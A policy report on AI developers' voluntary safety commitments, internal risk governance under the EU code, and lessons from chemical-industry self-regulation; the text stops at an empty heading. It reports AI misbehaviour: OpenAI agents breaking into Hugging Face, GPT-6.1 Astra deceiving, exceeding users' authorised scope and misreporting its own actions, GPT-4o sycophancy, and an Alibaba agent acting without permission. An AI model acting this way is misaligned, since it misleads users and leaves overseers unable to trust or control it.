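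Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration and accepting that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But Anjinho urged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. The Ombudsman made this request public two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

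The Commission doesn't have to follow these suggestions, and it is under pressure to move faster. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes proposals from October to speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies a bigger role. But the Commission has some leverage over CEN and CENELEC, since it pays them grants to develop the AI standards and could ask for published minutes in return.

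## Do firms keep safety promises that nobody enforces?

Firms keep some of the safety promises that nobody enforces, mostly those that cost them little or suit their business anyway. They have been much less reliable with expensive promises, such as holding back a model that turns out to be too dangerous. Many of these promises have no deadline, and no authority checks whether firms keep them, whereas even a postponed law has a date when it takes effect. The evidence on whether firms keep their promises comes mainly from outsiders who compare what companies said with what they later published.

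### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have red teams attack their models
- share information about risks
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated audio and images
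- report publicly on what their models can do
- research risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

Wang and colleagues split these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. They counted only what each company had published itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

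One indicator concerns the promise to set up a "robust insider threat detection program", which is meant to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions such a programme. OpenAI didn't get the point. The scorers knew of an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", but press reports didn't count. Salesforce didn't get the point either, because it offers its customers protection against insider threats but had published nothing to show that it protects its own AI systems from them. Palantir got the point by default because, as far as the scorers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models.

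Only Anthropic earned this point, for mentioning the programme in a policy. The scorers could not check whether the programme would catch a thief.

Palantir's default points are also why the study gives two averages for the promise to protect model weights, 23% if Palantir gets full marks and 17% if it gets zero. Ten other companies scored zero. Default points matter even more for the best result, an average of 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies make no models that produce either, so they got full marks by default. Without these default points, the companies earned about 50% of the points available to them.

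The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, while two people choosing yes or no by coin flip would agree on about 50%. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. For instance, the companies promised "protecting children" without saying what that would involve.

### Promises and existing habits

The study doesn't capture what companies did in private. It also can't show whether making a promise changed what a company did, because it has no scores from before 2023 and no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. Salesforce, for example, got its point for protecting children because of its role in a task force against child abuse material, but the source for this dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed.

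Companies that already worked on safety may have been more willing to sign. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business practices fitted the promises better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. These six are among the largest or best-funded companies in the study, so they could more easily afford red teams and long reports.

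### A C+ at best

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and is much harsher. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

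Anthropic met 80% of Wang and colleagues' indicators but did much worse in the institute's review, partly because the two groups asked different questions. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had done something to meet each promise, and gave credit even if it undermined the promise elsewhere. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with the charity Thorn, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The institute's reviewers asked whether a company's practices were good enough for the dangers involved.

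The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The best documented case is Anthropic, which removed its pledge in February 2026. One reviewer criticised OpenAI for letting its requirements depend on what competitors do, and judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks.

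How much of these pledges remains depends on how strictly one reads them. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports conditions for halting development in eight of twelve published policies, including those of all four companies. The count predates Anthropic's change but includes the OpenAI framework that the reviewer criticised. A promise to stop unless a competitor carries on still counts as a condition for stopping, but it is much weaker than an unconditional promise.

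The index's evidence shows that companies have kept the option of releasing unsafe systems, which is worrying, but not that they have decided to do so. It therefore doesn't quite support the claim by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

Nobody outside the institute can recalculate the index's results, because the reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The index also lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they disclose so little.

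Critics can also question the publisher's neutrality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing an open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could have excellent safety practices and still disagree with the letter.

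Mistral, which publishes its model weights, told Axios that the index penalises companies that do this because their customers can build in their own safety controls. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, since a developer can't monitor how people use a model that runs on their own computers. But it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit.

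### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company promised a specific document by a specific date. The law firm Freshfields says the companies agreed to publish frameworks setting out the thresholds at which they considered risks "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risks below them. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 20 organisations have agreed to the commitments, and the frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

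Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks in 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline arrived. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The two remaining signatories are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on devices.

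The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published safety frameworks by June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline. The main consequence for both companies has been bad publicity.

A company can publish a framework without putting it into use. The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's status is based on its own answer to the survey. Companies can also change their frameworks after publishing them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, any of which would satisfy a promise to publish a framework.

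The other half of the Seoul promise, not to build or release a model whose risks are intolerable, is much harder to check. Freshfields' summary mentions no exception based on what competitors do, so a company that adds one seems to be breaking the promise. But each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. It can reply that none of its models poses intolerable risks, and outsiders would need its internal test results to dispute that.

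### Promises by Chinese developers

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, found them strikingly similar to the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to use red teams to find severe threats, be open about what their frontier models can and can't do, and set up internal structures to keep those models secure.

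Outsiders can check very few safety promises. A company can run a red team without publishing the results, or set up a safety department without telling anyone outside. The promise to be open is the easiest to test, and companies' record on it is poor. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published neither a safety framework nor a detailed description of how their models should behave. It gave each of them a D or D- for sharing information, and gave Meta a D+.

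Some of these firms do disclose problems. The institute's reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud for being more open than its peers about misaligned behaviour in its models, and for responding properly after one of its AI agents acted without permission. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. Its chief executive also signed the letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, but the company still hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

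Voluntary promises also play a different role in China, where the law already requires generative AI providers to remove unlawful content, retrain their models if necessary and report the matter to the authorities. This rule mainly concerns content and has little to do with catastrophic risks. The reports go to the government, so a foreign researcher who finds nothing on a company's website can't conclude that the company has reported nothing.

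Some Chinese organisations want promises to be easier to check. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and MiniMax, calls for countries to coordinate verification so that outsiders can compare safety commitments and track how companies carry them out. The report doesn't represent those companies' positions, and METR lists MiniMax among the Seoul signatories without a framework.

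### Which promises do companies keep?

Companies might keep promises that take few resources to keep, that outsiders can see them keep, or that are worded too precisely to allow excuses. The table compares some of the White House promises and the Seoul framework on all three factors. The counts come from Wang and colleagues and METR, and the other columns are rough judgements.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence | Cost to the company | Visible? | Precise? |
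|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 of 16 | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 | Low; also good advertising | Yes | Fairly |
| Advance AI safety research | 12 of 16 | Moderate | Yes | No |
| Publish a safety framework | 12 of 20 | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
| Add AI systems to a bug bounty programme | 7 of 16 | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 of 16 | High; may reveal problems | Yes | Fairly |
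| Share non-public risk information with governments | 2 of 16 | High; may reveal problems | Partly | No |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 | High; may delay products | Hardly | No |
| Detect insider threats | 1 of 15, without Palantir | Moderate | Hardly | Fairly |

The best explanation is that companies kept the promises that were easiest to keep. Even among closely related promises, fewer companies kept the more demanding ones. All 16 companies joined a forum on safety standards, which they could do by becoming members of a consortium run by the US government. Only seven belonged to a forum that clearly shares sensitive information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share such information with the government.

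Visibility only partly explains which promises companies keep. All 16 companies published reports on what their models can do, but only five published reports on safety tests, which are just as visible. Capability reports help to sell the product, while safety reports may put customers off. Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so promises that outsiders can hardly check, such as detecting insider threats, would have scored badly even if every company had kept them.

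Precise wording also doesn't predict which promises companies keep. "Advancing AI safety research" and "empowering trust and safety teams" are both vague, but 12 companies got the point for the first and two for the second. A company can meet the first by publishing a few papers, while the second may require it to let a safety team delay a product.

Precision matters more once a company has broken its promise. Anyone can see that Mistral has no framework, but it is almost impossible to prove that a company has failed to "advance privacy". Scope can matter just as much. The first version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. On a strict reading, a company that never built such a model had promised nothing about the models it was already selling.

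A pledge to pause is probably the most expensive safety promise to keep, and four leading developers have weakened theirs. The evidence is limited because few such promises exist and rich companies can afford to keep more of them than poor ones. But it suggests that a promise to pause is most likely to fail when the company would have to act on it.

### Are voluntary promises worth having?

Supporters of voluntary promises point first to speed, since the White House got seven companies to agree to external testing and better security without a vote in Congress. The promises also remained in place, at least on paper, when the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

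Wang and colleagues mention flexibility as another advantage of voluntary promises. Companies can try different ways of meeting a promise, whereas under a law they may concentrate on whatever reduces their legal risk. This flexibility is useful while tests go out of date so quickly. Companies can also apply the same promise in many countries.

The strongest argument for voluntary promises is that they can prepare the way for law. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, Anthropic soon took it up, and the Seoul signatories followed the next year. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. Lawmakers could copy what companies had already tried, and companies would find it hard to claim that the task was impossible. But lawmakers can also copy the weaknesses. Under SB 53, for example, each company still describes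 its own thresholds.

Critics reply that a promise can make a company look responsible before it has done anything. Wang and colleagues found companies claiming more than their evidence supported. Meta, for example, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models, which it would probably have done anyway. Even the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave companies that had no framework slightly higher marks if they had signed safety commitments, although one reviewer called the commitments "generic and used only as a reference".

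A more serious charge is that promises delay legislation by persuading politicians that the problem is being handled. There is little evidence either way. California passed its law after the companies made their promises, so the promises didn't prevent it, but nobody knows whether it would have passed sooner without them. Wang and colleagues note that there is still hardly any evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better for AI.

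On balance, the promises have probably done some good. More companies have safety frameworks now than before the Seoul summit, although the prospect of laws in Europe and California may also have encouraged this. The promises have done less to restrain companies when safety conflicts with an important release, and governments that rely on them for that restraint are taking a considerable risk.

Governments could get more out of such promises without passing a law. Wang and colleagues recommend wording each promise so that everyone knows what evidence would show it had been kept, and tailoring it to the company's work. In 2024, for example, the White House gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks in a set of promises on sexual images made without consent. Wang and colleagues also suggest that companies report, six months after signing, what they have done about each promise and whether they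 would have done it anyway. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its promises alongside its actions. Such a page relies on the company's own account, but it gives outsiders specific claims to check.

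## Can a firm's own awareness of risk take the place of an enforcer?

A firm's own awareness of risk can sometimes take the place of an enforcer, but it is least dependable when acting on a warning would be expensive. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model that had done badly in the company's own safety tests, apparently without an order from any authority. In April 2025, however, it had released an update that some of its testers had doubts about.

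### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

When a company says it takes risk seriously, it may mean that its staff know about a danger, that somebody has the authority to act on it, or that the company will act even when doing so is expensive. A company can lack any one of these and still have the others. Anthropic could have taken its cyber tests offline at any time, but for months it didn't know that they had internet access. At another company, a safety team might know about a flaw but have no power to delay the product. Or a chief executive who knows about the flaw and could delay the product might decide that a delay is too expensive.

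A developer that knows the risk may still find it too expensive to prevent, because it would pay for only part of the damage. Suppose a developer believes that its new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, or $100 million in expected damage. It expects to pay a tenth of any damage, so its own expected loss is $10 million. It could remove the danger by postponing the release for a month, which would cost it $50 million in sales. A company that considers only its own losses will release the model without the delay, although the expected damage is twice what the delay would cost.

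The managers in this example already know the odds. An enforcer could change their decision with a ban or a large enough fine. Without an enforcer, the company needs people who care about harm to outsiders and have enough power to change the decision.

### Four jobs in the EU code

Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how a company can organise this. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute defines four responsibilities and who can hold them.

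| Responsibility | Task | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Help with this work and check it, including by assessing risks | An executive who doesn't run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
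| Assurance | Tell the board or independent council whether the company's risk management is adequate | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside help where appropriate |

Suppose the head of research wants to release an agent that can use a customer's computer. The head of research is responsible for the risk that the agent will delete files, and probably understands it best, but also has the most to gain from a quick release. The chief risk officer therefore assesses the risk separately. Internal auditors check whether both followed the company's procedures, and the board committee hears the results. In a smaller company, one board member can do the committee's job.

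Commitment 8 doesn't give any of these people a veto. The code bars a company from releasing a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, but the company chooses who decides that. A chief risk officer can object to a release, be overruled, and still have done everything the job requires.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which is easy to overlook. A monitoring team that runs long tests needs the same chips as the researchers training the next model, and if the head of research controls the chips, the tests may have to wait.

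The last part of Commitment 8 is a duty to promote a "healthy risk culture", meaning habits that lead people to notice, report and act on risks. The code gives seven examples. For instance, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and pay and promotion don't reward recklessness. Staff also say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and they use the internal reporting channels.

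These signs are useful but easy to misread. A reporting channel with no reports could mean that nothing is wrong or that staff are afraid to report, which is presumably why the code specifies channels that people actively use. A company can also survey its staff well and then ignore their warnings.

Companies have had some trouble working out what Commitment 8 requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) addresses how to interpret it and what companies should do first. The study focuses on the four responsibilities, which most need clarification. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules, and compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses this analysis to set priorities for each part of the commitment and to provide a detailed checklist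 for the four responsibilities.

A checklist should help with wording such as "suitable" and "appropriate", which appears throughout Commitment 8. An outsider could use one to check whether a chief risk officer exists and also runs a product team, but would find it much harder to check whether that officer has ever changed a decision.

### Who can stop a release?

Most frontier developers' published frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision about a dangerous model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

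Eight of the 12 companies scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Under many frameworks, the company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, which leaves staff with no definite commitment to insist on.

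Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion. It would score 75% on risk governance (roles, oversight and audit), where the median is 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, where the median is 17%. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. Immature tests therefore do little to justify operating without a risk officer or an internal auditor.

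The scores cover what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. A company may have a powerful risk officer whom its framework never mentions, or give an impressive job title to someone with no influence. The researchers also checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was.

The Future of Life Institute graded governance more broadly in its index, including company structure and whistleblower protection. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four companies failed. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that reviews evidence on dangerous capabilities. It found no clear sign of which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the company leaders' agreement.

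Leaders should arguably be able to overrule a safety group, because test results are often ambiguous, somebody has to make the final decision, and a group that answers only for safety has little reason to accept any risk. But a chief executive who can overrule the group in private faces almost no consequences for doing so. A reasonable compromise would be to require the chief executive to give the board written reasons before the release.

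Some boards can do more than others to manage risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists decision-making panels, oversight committees, trusts and ethics boards as ways to guide developers, and notes that leaders' commitment and incentives often affect how a risk policy works in practice. Board members who own shares that will rise with a successful launch have some of the same incentives as the executives they supervise.

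### How many firms act on the risks they recognise?

Ordinary companies that use AI often recognise risks they do nothing about. The survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey asked business leaders in several regions and industries which AI risks their organisations considered relevant and which they actively mitigated. These were some of the answers for 2025:

| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated |
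|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% |

If every organisation that mitigated a risk also considered it relevant, about 96% of those that considered inaccuracy relevant mitigated it (71 ÷ 74), compared with only about 66% for autonomous or unintended actions (29 ÷ 44). This is probably because inaccurate answers quickly annoy customers, and a company can reduce them by having staff check the output. An AI agent may exceed its instructions only rarely, and there are fewer accepted ways to prevent it.

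More than half of the respondents didn't consider autonomous or unintended actions relevant. That may be sensible for a company that only uses AI to draft emails, but it could be a serious oversight for one whose agents issue refunds.

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of respondents that considered inaccuracy relevant rose from 60% to 74%, and the share that reported mitigating it rose from 55% to 71%. These increases are consistent with awareness leading to action, but both could also have happened because companies were using AI for more important work. Respondents also judged for themselves what counted as "actively mitigated", which could cover anything from a monthly meeting to a complete redesign.

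The share of organisations that rated their response to AI incidents as excellent or good also fell, from 67% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. They may have got worse at responding, or they may have become more honest after more practice. Among the 8% that reported any incidents in 2025, half had between three and five, up from 30% the year before. Another 5% didn't know whether they had had one.

The share of organisations with no department primarily responsible for AI governance fell from 9% to 5%. Only 14% of respondents named a lack of executive support as a main obstacle to responsible AI, but the survey polled business leaders, who may be reluctant to blame themselves. These figures are also weak evidence about frontier developers, which know far more about AI risks than a typical company and stand to lose more by slowing down.

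### OpenAI withholds a model

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 are the best recent evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes slow down voluntarily. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training for its next model, Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

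OpenAI also said in early August that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The timing was awkward for business because, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected share sales, and Anthropic had just insisted that it didn't need to slow down.

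The clearest case came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) identifies two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor, one on staying within the scope that users had authorised and the other on reporting its own actions.

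A model with both faults is hard to supervise because it may do something nobody asked for and then not report it. OpenAI's staff found the problem, and its leaders used their authority to stop the launch a few weeks before the planned date. This is evidence against the view, held by some safety critics, that companies will release whatever they have built.

OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence that awareness alone is enough. It came two months after a notorious break-in, when another incident would have been especially damaging. The European Commission had also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August. The test result was unusually easy to interpret because the company could compare the new model directly with its predecessor. The delay was probably short, since Google's researchers included a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Humanity's First Exam* in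 November.

Outsiders also tend to hear about the models a company withholds but not the warnings it overrules. OpenAI did not choose the timing of this announcement, because the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the decision earlier that day, but it did choose the tests and the passing score. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. The next company with a similar result might set a lower standard, and the public would have no say in that either.

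### A warning that OpenAI overruled

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company reported the following month that its usual tests had looked good and that a trial with a small share of users had gone well. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process included no specific test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong.

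OpenAI went ahead with the update, mainly because users in the trial had liked the new version. It turned out to be so sycophantic that the company began withdrawing it three days later and admitted the launch had been a mistake.

In this case, the people who noticed the problem were able to report it, and the people in charge considered their warning. They overruled it because it was a vague impression and the numbers were favourable. This is likely to happen often while tests are immature, because experienced staff will sometimes notice a problem before anyone can measure it, and a company that acts only on measured problems will miss those warnings.

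This doesn't prove that OpenAI ignores serious danger. The testers' concern was mild, and the company was able to withdraw the update and did so quickly. It also promised to block future launches over problems of this kind, even if it couldn't measure them well and user trials looked good. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was consistent with that promise, but by then OpenAI had test results showing the problem. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would cancel a major launch because a few testers had a bad feeling.

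### Staff who speak up

Employees can warn a company about problems that its tests miss, but only if they think speaking up is safe and worthwhile. An engineer who notices that a safety test was cut short may have to report it to the manager who wanted the test finished. If the engineer expects that reporting it will lead to a poor performance review, or that nothing will happen, the company may never learn of the problem.

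The EU code treats the absence of retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Under the code, retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile workplace when a company uses them against people who inform the authorities about risks on reasonable grounds. A company that follows the code's examples also tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.

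A company can have a good whistleblowing policy and still discourage employees from speaking up. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's policy as reasonable, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee who has watched a former colleague get into legal trouble will probably give that more weight than the policy. At Z.ai, the institute found no clear whistleblowing channel. It also had no reports of incidents there, but that is weak evidence that all is well when employees have no clear way to report problems.

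Anonymous staff surveys could provide better evidence. If 80% of a product team but only 40% of a safety team said they felt comfortable challenging a release, a board would have good reason to investigate. The code suggests such surveys but doesn't require companies to publish the results, and companies with bad results have a reason to keep them private.

Employees also need somewhere to go if the company doesn't listen. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter recommended that the EU's AI Office set up a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and deadlines for a response. Managers may also take an internal complaint more seriously if they know the employee can go to an outside authority.

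### Stop rules and outside witnesses

A written stop rule makes it easier for staff to insist on a delay. Suppose a company decides in January that nobody outside the testing team may use a new model that is worse than its predecessor at reporting its own actions. If a model fails that test in June, the head of product has to ask for an exception, ideally in writing and from a board committee. If the rule said only that the company "may consider" a delay, the testers would have to persuade the head of product to delay a week before launch.

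The Future of Life Institute's index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand instead of afterwards. OpenAI has since adopted something like this for Astra and similar models, which must go through a "blocking" alignment evaluation before employees can use them. The Hugging Face break-in probably influenced the decision more than the recommendation did.

A stop rule should also cover unclear results. Otherwise a company can avoid a failing result by running a weak test, or by stopping a good one early. The rule could count a result of "cannot rule out" as a failure, which is close to how OpenAI handled Astra's cyber capabilities in August. Such a rule will sometimes delay a harmless model, so managers will be tempted to weaken it.

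A company has more reason to keep its own safety rules if outsiders will find out when it doesn't. Under the EU code, a company must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, and about a death within ten. Its later reports must include any relevant patterns, such as data on near misses. But a company can break its own rules without causing a reportable incident. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the AI Act, but future incidents may not be.

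*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies also escape scrutiny for the judgements behind their safety claims, such as when they stopped testing and what they counted as a conclusive result. It proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide. The code already requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions on risk and give the information to the AI Office if it asks. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and the summaries that companies publish don't have to mention that the chief risk officer opposed a release.

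Disclosure of that kind could change a company's decision even without a fine. In the earlier example, the developer saved $40 million by releasing the dangerous model, because a delay would have cost $50 million and its own expected loss from the release was only $10 million. Suppose it also had to tell the AI Office and its investors that it had overruled its chief risk officer. If it expected to lose more than $40 million in sales and share value as a result, it would be better off waiting a month.

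## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Self-regulation has worked best where experts could see how well each firm was performing and the worst firms faced consequences. The clearest success is the American nuclear power industry after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By contrast, the American chemical industry's best-known programme had no outside inspectors in the 1990s and never expelled a member. Its members reduced pollution no faster than other firms.

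### A simple model of compliance

A firm that cares only about money will comply with a standard if

c < b + p(F + R)

Here c is the cost of complying, b is the firm's own benefit from complying, such as fewer breakdowns, and p is the chance that somebody discovers a breach. If that happens, the firm pays a legal penalty F and loses R in other ways, such as through lost customers, higher insurance premiums or a damaged reputation.

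Suppose complying costs the firm $10 million and saves it $2 million. There is no legal penalty, so F = 0, but a scandal would cost the firm $20 million in lost business. If the chance of discovery is 50%, complying is worth 2 + 0.5 × 20 = $12 million, so the firm complies. If the chance is only 20%, complying is worth $6 million, and the firm does better by ignoring the standard. The two choices cost the same when p = (c − b)/(F + R) = 8/20, or 40%.

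The firm's customers would be just as angry in both cases, but they are less likely to find out in the second. Weak tests therefore make both reputational damage and fines less effective as deterrents. At a 20% chance of discovery, a $20 million fine would only just bring the firm back to the tipping point. At 5%, the fine would have to be $140 million.

False alarms further weaken the incentive to comply. If a test also wrongly flags a share q of compliant firms, complying no longer fully protects a firm from blame, so p in the formula becomes p − q. In the example with a 50% chance of discovery, a false-alarm rate of 15% reduces the right-hand side from $12 million to $9 million, and the firm stops complying.

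Firms won't necessarily supply the missing information themselves. Johnston points out in a Harvard working paper that if every company has a reason to hide bad news and exaggerate good news, the market can't rely on what companies report. Private certificates help only if people have a reason to believe the certifier.

### Responsible Care

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also found that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt. In a chapter published by the National Academies, Nash observes that trade associations have imposed such codes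 in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

Most of the more than 100 practices in the codes were process requirements. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently fell short, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

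King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that American plants must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and between 130 and 160 of those firms were members of the programme at any time. They weighted chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's pollution with the level expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business.

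Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year on the measure of relative pollution. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms. They are therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it didn't make members improve faster.

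The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted pollution by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. This may be because Responsible Care drew attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their pollution more carefully, or already made the easy improvements. The study measured only pollution, so it can't show whether members became better at preventing accidents.

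*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies three common problems with self-regulation programmes: some firms stay out and still benefit from the industry's better image (free riding), badly run firms may join to hide their record (adverse selection), and members may stop trying (moral hazard). *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) also found collective action problems in Responsible Care. In the model, membership can lower p by making good and bad firms look alike, and it can lower R by giving a firm something to cite in its defence after an accident.

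The industry responded to the research by pointing out that it had since replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes have three things in common: pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on members, and a forum for changing the rules.

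### ISO 14001 and the Clean Air Act

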